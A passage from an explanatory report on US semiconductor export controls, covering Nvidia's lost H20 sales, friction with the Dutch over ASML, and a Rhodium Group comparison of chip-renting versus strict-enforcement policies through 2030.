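The controls cost Nvidia heavily at first. In the quarter to July 2025, its H20 sales fell by $4 billion from the quarter before, about 12% of its $33.8 billion data-centre computing revenue. It sold no H20s in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, though it sold about $650 million worth elsewhere. Its computing revenue was still 50% higher than a year earlier. Because memory and packaging are now scarce, Nvidia can serve other customers with most of the parts that a Chinese order would have used. The loss would grow if the shortage ended or Chinese buyers switched permanently to Huawei.

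Toolmakers are less able to replace Chinese customers, so controls on equipment cause more trouble with allies, such as the dispute with the Dutch government over ASML's sales. That dispute has not ended cooperation, but the United States needs Dutch and Japanese help for any control on lithography or servicing to work.

Chinese investment in substitutes could become the most serious drawback of the controls, because it might eventually undo their benefit. Beijing's spending began before the controls, so they account for only part of it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares two policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. In the other, it stops smuggling and uncontrolled renting and withdraws the H200 licences. The figures below show, for each policy, the computing power that would be installed in the United States as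 a multiple of all the computing power available to Chinese companies.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow renting through American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement produces a larger lead in every column. But if strict enforcement caused Chinese production to grow quickly, and generous access would have kept it slow, both policies would lead to the same fivefold gap in 2030. Strict controls would then help only by widening the lead in the years before. Rhodium Group thinks Washington is more likely to waver between the two policies, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation.
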